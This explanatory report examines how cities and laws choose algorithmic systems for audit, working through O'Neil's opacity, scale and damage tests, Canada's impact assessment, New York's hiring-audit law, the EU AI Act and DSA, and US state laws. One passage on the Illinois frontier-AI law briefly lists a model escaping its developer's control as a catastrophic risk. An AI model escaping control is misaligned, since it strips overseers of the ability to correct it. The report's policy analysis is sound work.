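O'Neil's tests are probably not independent. If a company hides how its system works, the screener may be unable to answer the question about damage. Counting "don't know" as yes is sensible, but the company's secrecy then produces a yes on both tests.

If all three tests always agree, every rule flags the same 45 harmful systems and 285 harmless ones, so the second and third tests add nothing. Suppose instead that the tests always agree on half of the systems and are independent on the rest. Requiring all three then catches 41 harmful systems, slightly more than if the tests were independent on every system, but false alarms rise from 26 to 155. Requiring at least two catches 47 with 245 false alarms, and requiring at least one catches 47 with 455.

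O'Neil's loose wording causes a different problem, because by her standards nearly every system is opaque and could grow. If the answers on opacity and scale are yes for all 1,000 systems, a rule that requires two yes answers flags the whole list, and so does a rule that requires only one. The other three rules flag the same systems as the damage test alone, catching 45 harmful systems and raising 285 false alarms.

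A strict threshold for scale doesn't solve this, because a system's size is a poor guide to whether it hurts anyone. Suppose half of the harmful systems and half of the harmless ones are above the threshold, while the other two tests work as before. If the city required all three, it would catch only 20 of the 50 harmful systems, half as many as it would catch with the other two alone.

The main argument for putting the stakes first is that the three tests are evidence of different things. Requiring an audit when a system meets two of the three works well in the invented example because each test there is equally good evidence of harm. But opacity is better evidence of how much an audit would add, and scale is better evidence of how many people a fault would reach, so both are more useful for deciding which audits to do first than for deciding which systems must be audited.

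### What the rules would have decided

The next table applies the rules to systems that have real counterparts. A system counts as opaque if the people it is used to judge can't get reasons they could check. It counts as large if it is used to judge more than 10,000 people a year or if many institutions share it. It counts as damaging if the stakes are high, even if no one has proved harm. The weighted-score and stakes-first rules give the same result for every system here, so they share a column.

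| System and use | Opaque | Large | Damaging | All three | Two of three | Weighted score or stakes first | Any one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSI–R in sentencing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Audit | Audit | Audit | Audit |
| FICO score in lending | No | Yes | Yes | Pass | Audit | Audit | Audit |
| Credit history in hiring | Yes | Yes | Yes | Audit | Audit | Audit | Audit |
| IMPACT, with value-added scores | Yes | No | Yes | Pass | Audit | Audit | Audit |
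| Robodebt | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Audit | Audit | Audit |
| Health-care algorithm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Audit | Audit | Audit | Audit |
| LLM that ranks résumés | Yes | Yes | Yes | Audit | Audit | Audit | Audit |
| General chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Audit | Audit | Audit | Audit |
| LLM that corrects memos | Yes | Yes | No | Pass | Audit | Pass | Audit |
| Spam filter | Yes | Yes | No | Pass | Audit | Pass | Audit |

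If only systems that meet all three tests must be audited, IMPACT, the opening example of O'Neil's book, is exempt. Washington had only about 4,000 teachers, too few to meet the scale test. Robodebt is also exempt if the screener judges opacity only by whether the formula was secret. Requiring two of the three tests catches both systems, but it also sends the spam filter and the memo corrector to audit.

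The entry for FICO is the most debatable. O'Neil largely approves of the score, and most people rejected by one lender can try another. But the stakes depend on the worst plausible case, which is a poor borrower whom every lender refuses because of the same mistaken record. Auditing the score wouldn't mean O'Neil was wrong about it. Its audit would come after the LSI–R's, because borrowers can see and correct their credit reports.

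The scale mark for using credit history in hiring assumes that the city adds similar entries together, because a single employer may check only a few hundred reports.

The stakes-first rule gives a sensible answer in every row, but this is weak evidence for the rule, because anyone who draws up a scale of stakes after reading about these systems will make sure that it catches them.

### Why O'Neil's examples prove little

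The same problem affects the three tests. They fit every WMD in the book, but O'Neil picked those models to illustrate the definition. When a model fell short on scale, she relaxed the test, writing "So I count them." A test that classified every system as a WMD would fit her examples equally well.

Measuring missed cases requires harmful systems that somebody identified without using the tests, and measuring false alarms requires harmless ones. O'Neil describes some models she approves of, such as baseball statistics and her plans for family meals, but they are too few and too unlike a city's software to yield an error rate.

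Later collections of cases don't fill the gap. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 algorithms that critics wanted organisations to abandon. Organisations had abandoned 24 of them, including an Arkansas system that cut disabled people's hours of home care. Nobody in the state could explain the cuts to one of the people affected, and the state dropped the system three years later, after a court ruled against it.

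Johnson and colleagues chose their 40 cases to study how campaigns against algorithms succeed. The selection suits that purpose, but it would have two faults as a trial of O'Neil's tests. It includes no comparison group of harmless systems, and the researchers preferred cases with plenty of public documents. A system so secret that nobody ever complained about it could not be among the 40, although it is most important for a screen to find systems like that.

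A fairer trial would screen 100 systems chosen at random from a city's list and then audit them all, regardless of the screening result. This would give a good estimate of false alarms. But if 5 percent of systems are harmful, the sample would contain only about five harmful ones, and a screen that catches just 55 percent of harmful systems would catch all five about one time in twenty.

Checking only the systems that passed is cheaper, but it is a weak test of the screen. In the invented city, requiring all three tests leaves 14 harmful systems among the 938 that pass. If the city audited 50 of these 938 at random, it would have only about an even chance of finding a harmful one. Random checks are still worth doing, but a year in which they found no harmful systems wouldn't show that the screen works. Several cities could learn more by pooling their results.

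### Would two screeners agree?

The arithmetic so far assumes that all screeners would give the same answer on a test. In the invented example, two screeners who made independent mistakes would disagree about a harmless system 42 percent of the time on each test (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Whether a system was audited could then depend on who screened it.

No large study seems to have measured how consistently people apply O'Neil's tests. The nearest evidence comes from the EU's AI Act, which also asks organisations to sort their systems by risk. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, classified 106 systems under drafts of the law for its study *AI Act* (2023). The systems came from ordinary company departments such as marketing, finance and human resources. appliedAI asked whether each one was AI, whether the law covered it, whether the law banned it and, if not, whether it was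 high-risk.

The study classified 19 systems as high-risk, 44 as low-risk and one as possibly banned. It could not classify the remaining 42, or 40 percent. The high-risk share could therefore range from 18 to 58 percent, depending on how a regulator treated the unclear systems.

The unclear cases were concentrated in certain departments. Nine of the ten systems in human resources were clearly high-risk, and 13 of the 14 in marketing and sales were clearly low-risk, but seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear. Many of the problems came from definitions. The drafts treated some AI used for law enforcement as high-risk, including AI used on behalf of the authorities, but it is unclear whether a company that looks for money laundering because the law requires it is acting on their behalf. It is also unclear whether software that predicts machine breakdowns is a "safety component"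 if it isn't part of the machine.

appliedAI had some interest in finding the rules unclear, since it wanted lawmakers to make them more precise and worried that they would slow investment. It also acknowledged that the EU institutions drafting the law would probably treat most of the unclear cases as low-risk. Some of the doubt came from the descriptions rather than the law. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* acknowledges that missing details about some systems contributed to unclear classifications. And the study produced one shared set of answers, so it couldn't test whether different people agree, a question appliedAI itself put to the EU's institutions.

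A later study, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, had fewer unclear cases. It assessed the riskiest use of AI at each of 628 German start-ups and could not conclusively classify 69 of them, or 11 percent. Of the rest, 25.4 percent were high-risk. The final law may be clearer than the drafts, but the study also covered different systems and used a different method, which combined legal expertise with a language model and manual checks. The European Commission evidently thought more guidance was necessary, because it was still asking for comments on draft guidelines in June 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026).

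Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, built an online questionnaire from the final Act for people to classify systems themselves, and gave it to 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. In the first round, 11 people each classified a system from their own work while researchers observed. Only half of those who answered the follow-up question felt confident using the tool without help. In the second round, 21 of 67 people had difficulty with particular questions. The most common complaint was about the question of whether other EU product laws required an outside assessment of the system, which takes detailed legal knowledge to answer.

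The observers also noticed that several participants answered the question about banned practices by considering how someone might misuse their system, when the law required them to consider what it was for. This often led to the wrong class. The same could easily happen with a question about the worst thing a system could do to someone. A city's form should therefore state whether "worst" includes misuse, and give an example of a good answer. Schnitzer and colleagues found that people looked up definitions and examples more often than any other help.

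Their study measured difficulty and confidence, not whether the answers were right or whether two people would classify the same system alike.

Software doesn't remove the need for judgment either. *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024), a study of AI in phones and wearable devices, reports that a language model misclassified 15 percent of 138 possible uses under the Act. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested an AI system on invented scenarios. The system identified 88 percent of the high-risk scenarios, and 82 percent of those it labelled high-risk were high-risk. A city could use such a tool for a second opinion, but if it relied on the tool alone to clear systems, it would miss about one high-risk system in eight even at that level of accuracy.

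A city can measure agreement with fairly little work by having two officials separately fill in the form for the same 20 systems. If they disagree about five of them, the city should reword the questions that caused the disagreements before it screens the rest. Until then, any system they disagree about should get the higher of the two stakes ratings.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government already uses a weighted score. Its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning those that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A department answers the AIA's questions when it starts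 designing a system and again before putting it into use, and must publish the final result.

The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about the system's impact, such as its effects on rights, health and income and whether they are reversible, are worth up to 52 points. Questions about data are worth up to 55, the project 22, the system 17, the algorithm 15 and the type of decision 8. Another 41 questions ask what the department has done to reduce the risks. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the points for these questions can take 15 percent off its risk score.

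The final score, as a percentage of 169, places the system at one of four levels. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) explains what outside scrutiny each level requires.

| Level | Score | Peer review |
|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0 to 25 percent | None |
| II, moderate impact | 26 to 50 percent | At least one expert |
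| III, high impact | 51 to 75 percent | At least one expert |
| IV, very high impact | 76 to 100 percent | At least two experts |

Reviewers first check the department's answers and shouldn't continue until the department has dealt with any discrepancies. They then look at matters such as data quality, fairness and privacy. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into use. Reviewers must disclose conflicts of interest, including payment for the review and any part they had in designing the system.

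The review is more than a company's self-assessment but less than a fully external audit. The department chooses the reviewers, who may be public servants, though the guide recommends people from outside the department. They get access to the model "where possible" and needn't reproduce its results.

Because the score is a weighted total, grave stakes alone can't put a system in the top two levels. A department that gave the worst possible answer to every question about impact and the safest answer to every other question would score 52 out of 169, or 31 percent, which is level II, "moderate impact". Such a combination is unlikely, because a system that can ruin lives will usually score points elsewhere. The 15 percent discount can also lower a system's level. A risk score of 95 is 56 percent, or level III, but the discount reduces it to 48 percent, or level II.

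The rule for missing information is harder to defend. Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. A department that has never found out what happens to the people it refuses can therefore score lower than one that has checked and found a problem. For a screening test, it would be much safer to choose the option with the highest score when the answer is unknown.

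Peer review can correct such answers, but it is required only from level II upwards. If a department underestimates its risks enough to land in level I, where missed cases are most likely to be, no reviewer has to check the form. Publication gives outsiders a chance to notice the error if they know where to look.

Canada's employment department uses a machine-learning model to find employment insurance claims for which a recalculation would change nothing. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives the model a score of 30 and places it in level I, which requires no peer review and no notice to claimants. Officers recalculate a claim if the claimant asks, but without a notice she has little reason to ask, and she could miss a change in her benefit if the model is wrong. Level I is reasonable if the amount is small, so a screener would want to know the largest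 sum a claimant could lose.

Critics have also objected to the questions. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) describes some yes-or-no items, such as "Are the stakes of the decision very high?", as subjective and leaving no room for explanation. People consulted for the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's third review of the directive asked for more user-friendly questions and better completed assessments. In later testimony published by openparliament.ca, someone who had worked on the directive said that departments wanted to know what standard they had to meet, and that nobody had developed one.

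In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) had 38 university students try the AIA or one of two American questionnaires. Small teams assessed either an imaginary general-purpose video chatbot or a version that interviewed job applicants. Several students who used the AIA couldn't tell how their answers had produced the score. One pointed out that many of the questions about reducing risk covered only whether a procedure existed, not what it had to contain. Students assessing the general-purpose chatbot had particular trouble because they had to state on the form what decision the system would support, and their chatbot could support almost any.

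The exercise also gave some evidence that the wording of a form affects which dangers people notice. Only five students added stereotyping to their main concerns afterwards, and all five had used Microsoft's questionnaire. Concern about children appeared among students whose form had asked about children. The students had a one-paragraph description and less than 80 minutes, so officials who know their own system might do better. Johnson and Heidari didn't compare the scores of teams that assessed the same product, which would have shown how consistent the AIA is.

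Western News (2024) counted only 18 published assessments in the five years after the directive was introduced. Few systems may have qualified, or departments may have ignored the rule, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

A public register that Canada launched in November 2025 gives some idea of how many other systems are in use. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries. The systems came from 42 of more than 200 federal bodies, and 86 percent were for internal use. Many of them probably fall outside the directive, but internal systems can still do harm. One picks out "essential details" for officers who review applications to hire foreign workers. Applicants never see the tool, but an omission could affect the decision.

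Das and colleagues found that the entries describe the technology and the hoped-for efficiency in far more detail than the staff's training, their freedom to disagree or the system's likely errors. They studied the register's wording, not how the systems perform, so their results don't show that any of the 409 systems does harm. But a screener with only the register would know which systems use a language model, but not what happens to a person when one of them is wrong.

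## How laws now choose systems for audit

Canada's questionnaire gives every system a score. Most other laws are simpler and apply to any system that has a named use, such as hiring, or meets a numerical threshold, such as a number of users. Most of the triggers resemble one of O'Neil's tests, although the drafters weren't applying them.

| Law | What brings a system in | Nearest test | Who decides | Outside audit |
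|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Use in hiring or promotion | Damage | The employer | Yearly, for bias by sex and race |
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Scale | The European Commission | Yearly |
| EU AI Act | A place on a list of high-risk uses | Damage | The provider, at first | Only for some systems |
| Connecticut, hiring rules | An output that changes a decision about a worker | Damage | The employer | None |
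| Colorado, amended AI law | Use in decisions such as hiring | Damage | The deployer | None |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Computing power used in training, and revenue | Scale, loosely | The developer | Yearly from 2028 |

No law in the table uses opacity to choose which systems to audit. Several treat it as a fault to correct by requiring companies to tell people about a system. That is sensible, because nearly every system is opaque by O'Neil's standard.

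The Digital Services Act is the only one of these laws under which a public authority decides at the outset who is covered. Under the others, companies first decide for themselves whether they are covered, an approach that has worked badly in New York City.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded. The law chooses systems for audit by a narrow version of the damage test. The city council picked one kind of high-stakes decision and covered the tools employers use for it, no matter how few people each tool is used to assess.

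An employer can't use a covered tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. These candidates can ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer usually doesn't have to offer one.

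The law and its regulations, collected in City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), set three conditions for a covered tool:

- It makes predictions or classifications, and a computer at least partly chooses the inputs or their weights.
- It produces a simple output, such as a score, a tag, a ranking or a recommendation.
- The employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment.

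The first condition leaves out a questionnaire whose weights people chose by hand, even if it rejects thousands of applicants. The second may leave out an LLM that only summarises résumés.

The third condition causes the most trouble. Under the regulations, an employer meets it only by relying on the output alone, giving the output more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by a person.

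Suppose two employers buy the same résumé-scoring model. The first bases 40 percent of its decision on the score and 30 percent each on an interview and a work sample. It needs an audit because the score counts for more than any other factor. The second also bases 40 percent of its decision on the score, but 40 percent on the interview and 20 percent on the work sample. It needs no audit because the score only ties with the interview, though it would need one if it rejected people on the score alone before the interview. Applicants can't see these weights, and neither can the city unless it investigates.

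The audit is mostly arithmetic. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor divides the group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. The result is the impact ratio. In an example from the regulations, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants, or 51.7 percent, and 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 43.6 percent. White applicants have the highest rate, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 divided by 51.7, or 0.84. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

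US regulators treat a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign, and 0.84 is just above that. In the same example, Native American women fall below it, at 0.79, because the tool selected 7 of 17. One more selection would have raised their ratio to 0.90. Because a few people can change a small group's ratio this much, the regulations let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, but then nobody checks how the tool treats the smallest groups. In the audits that *Null Compliance* examined, 20 percent of the impact ratios were missing for this reason.

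Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking the law, although the figure might help somebody sue under other discrimination laws.

### When employers decide whether they are covered

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched employers' websites for audit reports and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 of 391 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit report.

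This doesn't prove that the rest broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be ignoring the law. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. The researchers wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs.

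The search took place only a few months after enforcement began and covered employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may be different for warehouses and shops. At least 116 bias audits were public by November 2024. But nobody knows how many employers use covered tools, so 116 could be most of the audits the law requires or a small fraction.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but people in the audit industry told researchers in a companion study that many hiring tools, and perhaps most, fall below that mark. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it.

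These accounts are compatible if employers publish mainly good results. Suppose 100 employers use covered tools, and half of the tools have a ratio below 0.8. If 20 employers with good results publish them and only one with bad results does, 20 of the 21 published audits, or about 95 percent, will show a ratio of at least 0.8.

Employers have a strong incentive to behave this way. A bad ratio can be costly in a discrimination lawsuit, while the penalty for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a full year. Letting employers exempt themselves undermines a screen more than carelessness would, because they have the most reason to exempt a tool when they suspect it is harmful, whereas careless employers would leave out harmful and harmless tools alike.

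Strong enforcement could change that calculation, but New York's has been weak. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints, and it received very few in the law's first two years, according to a New York State Comptroller audit published in December 2025. People can hardly complain about a tool they don't know about, and those who try may not reach the department. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the state auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never got there. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one test caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

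The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, on matters such as auditor independence, the data and the posting of results.

All 32 companies were on the list because they had published bias audits, so the department was checking employers that had at least tried to comply. Even a perfect review of them would not have found an employer that had wrongly decided the law didn't apply to it.

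The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up ways to find violations that no one has complained about, or to fully investigate the possible violations the auditors had found. The lack of evidence means little if the department doesn't look for violations.

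The city has a similar problem with its own software. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) covers a separate state audit, which pointed out that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use.

A city could fix much of this by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a short statement saying whether it uses software to score, rank or filter candidates. An employer that considered itself exempt would have to name the condition it didn't meet and give the weight of each criterion. The city could then check some exemptions at random, and an employer with no audit and no statement would clearly be breaking the law.

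### A threshold of 45 million users

The EU's Digital Services Act selects services by their number of users, which leaves less room for argument. It applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Companies publish their own user counts, but the European Commission decides which services to designate. A designated service must pay for an independent audit every year.

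This is O'Neil's scale test with a fixed threshold, and companies assess potential damage after they are designated. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) lists the risks they must assess, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, democratic processes and public health. The UK's Online Safety Act is less selective. It requires every platform it covers to assess the risk of illegal content, and the government expected many of the Act's duties to apply to about 25,000 firms.

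Under the Digital Services Act, auditors give a platform a conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative on each of its duties. The first reports, published in late 2024, generally passed a platform on most duties and failed it on some. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform whose only failure is a faulty form gets the same overall opinion as one that endangers children.

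A platform that doesn't get a fully positive audit report has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or to justify not doing so. New York employers don't have to respond to their audits.

The threshold works reasonably well for social media, where a fault in one recommendation system can affect people across much of a continent. The threshold would exclude most of O'Neil's examples, and the Act covers only online services anyway.

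Chatbots do not fit neatly into the Act because its audit duties apply to platforms and search engines. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold. But a service has no audit duties until the Commission designates it, and at the start of 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate ChatGPT. The scope of a designation also matters, because if it included only the search feature, an audit might not have to cover conversations about suicide in which the user never searches for anything.

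### A list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the stakes-first rule. It lists uses that lawmakers consider high-risk, including hiring, managing workers, credit scoring, granting or reclaiming public benefits, and predicting whether people will reoffend. The list would probably cover a European version of FICO's score or Washington's teacher ratings.

However, the Act applies only to AI, and it excludes software that merely follows rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging formula would probably fall outside the Act for that reason, even though reclaiming benefits is on the list.

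Providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, can also claim the Act's exemption if their system doesn't profile people. Besides systems for narrow procedural tasks, the exemption covers those that improve work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier decisions without replacing human review, or only prepare for an assessment. The provider decides whether its system meets one of these conditions and must write down its reasons. A regulator can ask to see them and overrule the provider.

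A company that sells an LLM for summarising complaints against people on benefits, for example, could describe the summaries as preparation for an official's decision. Even an honest company may not know whether officials read anything else, so it isn't well placed to judge whether the exemption applies. The rules are also unclear enough that many providers could plausibly claim the exemption. appliedAI could not classify 40 percent of the systems it examined under drafts of the Act.

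Even a system that everyone agrees is high-risk usually won't get an outside audit. In seven of the list's eight areas, the provider checks its own system against the Act's requirements. In the eighth, biometrics (such as face recognition), an outside "notified body" must check the system if the provider hasn't fully applied official technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through those products' existing safety checks, which often involve an outside body.

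*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) was written mostly by employees of the audit firm BABL AI. It credits New York's law and the Digital Services Act with setting rules on who may be an auditor, but criticises the AI Act for having no guidelines on independence. That criticism is too broad, because the final Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the providers they assess. But most providers of high-risk systems will never need a notified body.

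The list has not yet been tested in practice. The rules for listed uses were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027, and postponed the rules for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Until regulators start checking, nobody can tell how many providers have wrongly exempted themselves.

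### Connecticut, Colorado and the turn to notices

In July 2026, O'Neil told the Super Data Science Podcast that Illinois and Connecticut had passed laws taking effect in 2027, and that many such laws "require auditing", though she was openly unsure of the details. Neither law requires an outside audit of a hiring tool, a credit score or a recidivism questionnaire.

Connecticut's law relies mostly on notices. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) requires employers that use a covered hiring tool from October 2027 to notify applicants in writing before making a decision. The notice must name the tool and explain its purpose, what personal data it uses, where that data came from and how the tool will assess it.

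Connecticut defines a covered tool more broadly than New York does. Its definition includes tools used for discipline and dismissal, and it applies whenever an output "meaningfully alters the outcome" of a decision. The employer that avoided a New York audit by giving the score and the interview equal weight would probably have to send notices in Connecticut.

Applicants will still not learn why a tool counted against them. An earlier version of the bill required employers to disclose the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, but lawmakers removed that requirement, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Companies can also withhold trade secrets if they tell the applicant they are doing so. The law therefore covers the first of the four questions about opacity, whether people are told, and only part of the second, whether they can see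 the inputs and the reasons.

Connecticut does give employers some reason to test their tools. Using a tool is no defence against a claim of discrimination, and a court may consider the quality, recency and results of any testing for bias. BABL AI, which sells audits, argues that a lack of testing will also count against an employer. That goes beyond the wording of Connecticut's law, which, unlike California's similar regulation, does not mention "the lack of evidence" of testing.

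The Connecticut law's closest equivalent to an audit is a pilot programme, voluntary for developers, that begins in July 2027. The state will approve up to five independent organisations to check whether AI models meet standards for preventing harm. Developers that pass can use the result as evidence if a private party sues them over an injury or property damage, but not if the state takes action against them. The state may learn a good deal about how to run such checks, but it won't find many harmful models this way, because developers that expect to fail can stay away.

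Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required many deployers of high-risk systems to assess the systems' impact every year, but not to hire an outside auditor. The state amended the law in May 2026, and the new version takes effect on January 1, 2027. BABL AI describes it as a system of notices with no audit requirement. Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* reports that it still covers employment decisions.

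Illinois made a similar choice for hiring. Since January 2026, state law has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, or from using AI in decisions about workers without notifying them. The law doesn't require an audit, and by June the state had postponed its detailed rules on the notices.

Notices are a useful addition to a screen but a poor replacement for the audit. They cost little to send and can reach people no auditor would ever talk to. But an applicant who reads one can't compare her result with thousands of others, so she has little chance of spotting bias.

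### The most capable models

The Illinois law O'Neil mentioned requires outside audits only of large companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It applies to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the law takes effect in January 2027 and the yearly audits start in January 2028.

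These numbers measure scale by the resources behind a model, whereas O'Neil means the number of people whose lives it affects. The law therefore exempts a small model even if it rejects a million job applicants. It may cover a huge model before anyone outside the company has used it. Such early coverage is reasonable for the dangers the law is meant to prevent, since a model that could help build a biological weapon might do great harm if someone stole it before its release.

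The definition of harm is just as narrow. A "catastrophic risk" must involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped create a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. None of O'Neil's examples would meet this definition. Nor would a series of suicides after conversations with a chatbot, however many, because each would be a separate incident.

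Each covered developer must publish a plan for managing these risks, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could be dangerous. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and whether its internal controls work. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares this audit with those under the Digital Services Act, because both require companies to show that their procedures work as intended.

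The Illinois audit depends heavily on the developer's own plan, so a developer could pass by following a weak one. The auditor must list every departure from the law, and the developer must publish the report, with redactions, and send it to the state's attorney general. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of a covered developer's annual revenue.

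The Illinois law may also limit what cities can do. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law reserves AI regulation to the state. If courts read that broadly, Chicago could not copy New York City's hiring law, although it could presumably still screen the systems its own departments use.

California and New York have similar laws for the largest developers, but neither state requires an outside audit. The law firm Akerman points out that neither state yet has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own safety plans. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and test them against attacks, but doesn't require outsiders to do this. A voluntary EU code of practice, however, calls for outside evaluators in many cases.

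Two developers have given outside evaluators access before any state required it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

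OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which describes its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

These evaluators may learn far more than an auditor who sees only a model's answers. Someone inside the company can read internal records and ask the staff about them, which nobody outside could do for COMPAS or the health-care software. Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The two groups are more alike in their access than in their authority. A bank examiner works for the government, and the bank can't refuse one. The AI companies chose their evaluators and agreed on the terms with them, and a developer with more to hide can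 decline such an agreement.

The arrangements also cover only the developers and their models, so they don't replace an audit of an employer that uses one of those models to rank job applicants.

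## What an audit can find once a system is flagged

A screen only selects systems for audit, so its value depends on what auditors can find in them. In the invented city with 50 harmful systems, putting the stakes first would send 45 of them to audit. If auditors recognised the harm in 60 percent of the harmful systems they examined, they would find 27. A perfect screen would raise that to only 30, but auditors who recognised 90 percent would find about 40 with the original screen.

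The 18 harmful systems that the weaker auditors missed might become harder to challenge, because each deployer could answer complaints with a clean report. In the podcast episode *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and O'Neil, 2026), O'Neil, herself an auditor, warned that audits can create a false sense of security and discussed why a checklist can't replace them.

### The Ethical Matrix

Once auditors at O'Neil's firm, ORCAA, have defined the use case, they ask each affected group how the system could hurt or help them. They record the answers in a grid called the Ethical Matrix, which has a row for each group and a column for each concern. In *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of ORCAA slides, colours mark the most serious risks. The auditors then measure whether these concerns are real and decide which need action first.

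For Washington's teacher scores, the rows would include teachers, pupils and the school district. Teachers would worry about losing their jobs through bad luck, and an auditor could test for this by checking how much a teacher's score changes from year to year. Pupils could lose a good teacher. The district might care most about cost, and an audit without the other rows could easily look only at that.

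An auditor then needs a way to measure each serious concern. In *Auditing as policy* (2023), a note for the OECD, O'Neil describes hiring software that gives applicants a "fit score" from 1 to 100 and sorts them into low, medium and high tiers. An auditor worried about bias against women could compare women's and men's average scores, their shares in each tier, or the shares that managers invite to interview.

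These measures can disagree. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women both have an average score of 60, but the men's scores are more spread out, so 200 men and only 120 women reach the high tier. Women then reach that tier at 60 percent of the men's rate, even though the averages are equal. The interview figures would also depend on the managers' choices, so they could show a bias that the software doesn't have.

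### A student loan example

O'Neil calls her way of judging such gaps Explainable Fairness. Her hypothetical example is software that sets interest rates on student loans. The lender could call its rates fair if the average rates for different racial groups differed by less than one point among borrowers with similar FICO scores. The following figures are invented.

| Borrowers | White: number | White: average rate | Black: number | Black: average rate |
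|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher FICO scores | 800 | 6.0% | 400 | 6.4% |
| Lower FICO scores | 200 | 10.0% | 600 | 10.6% |
| All | 1,000 | 6.8% | 1,000 | 8.9% |

The auditor starts with the overall gap of 2.1 points, which is too large. The lender replies that Black borrowers in this group have lower credit scores. If the auditor accepts credit scores as a valid reason, they then compare borrowers with similar scores. The gap is then 0.4 points in the higher band and 0.6 in the lower one, or about 0.5 on average, so the lender passes. If the gap had stayed large and the lender had no other valid reason, the auditor would have concluded that the rates were unfair.

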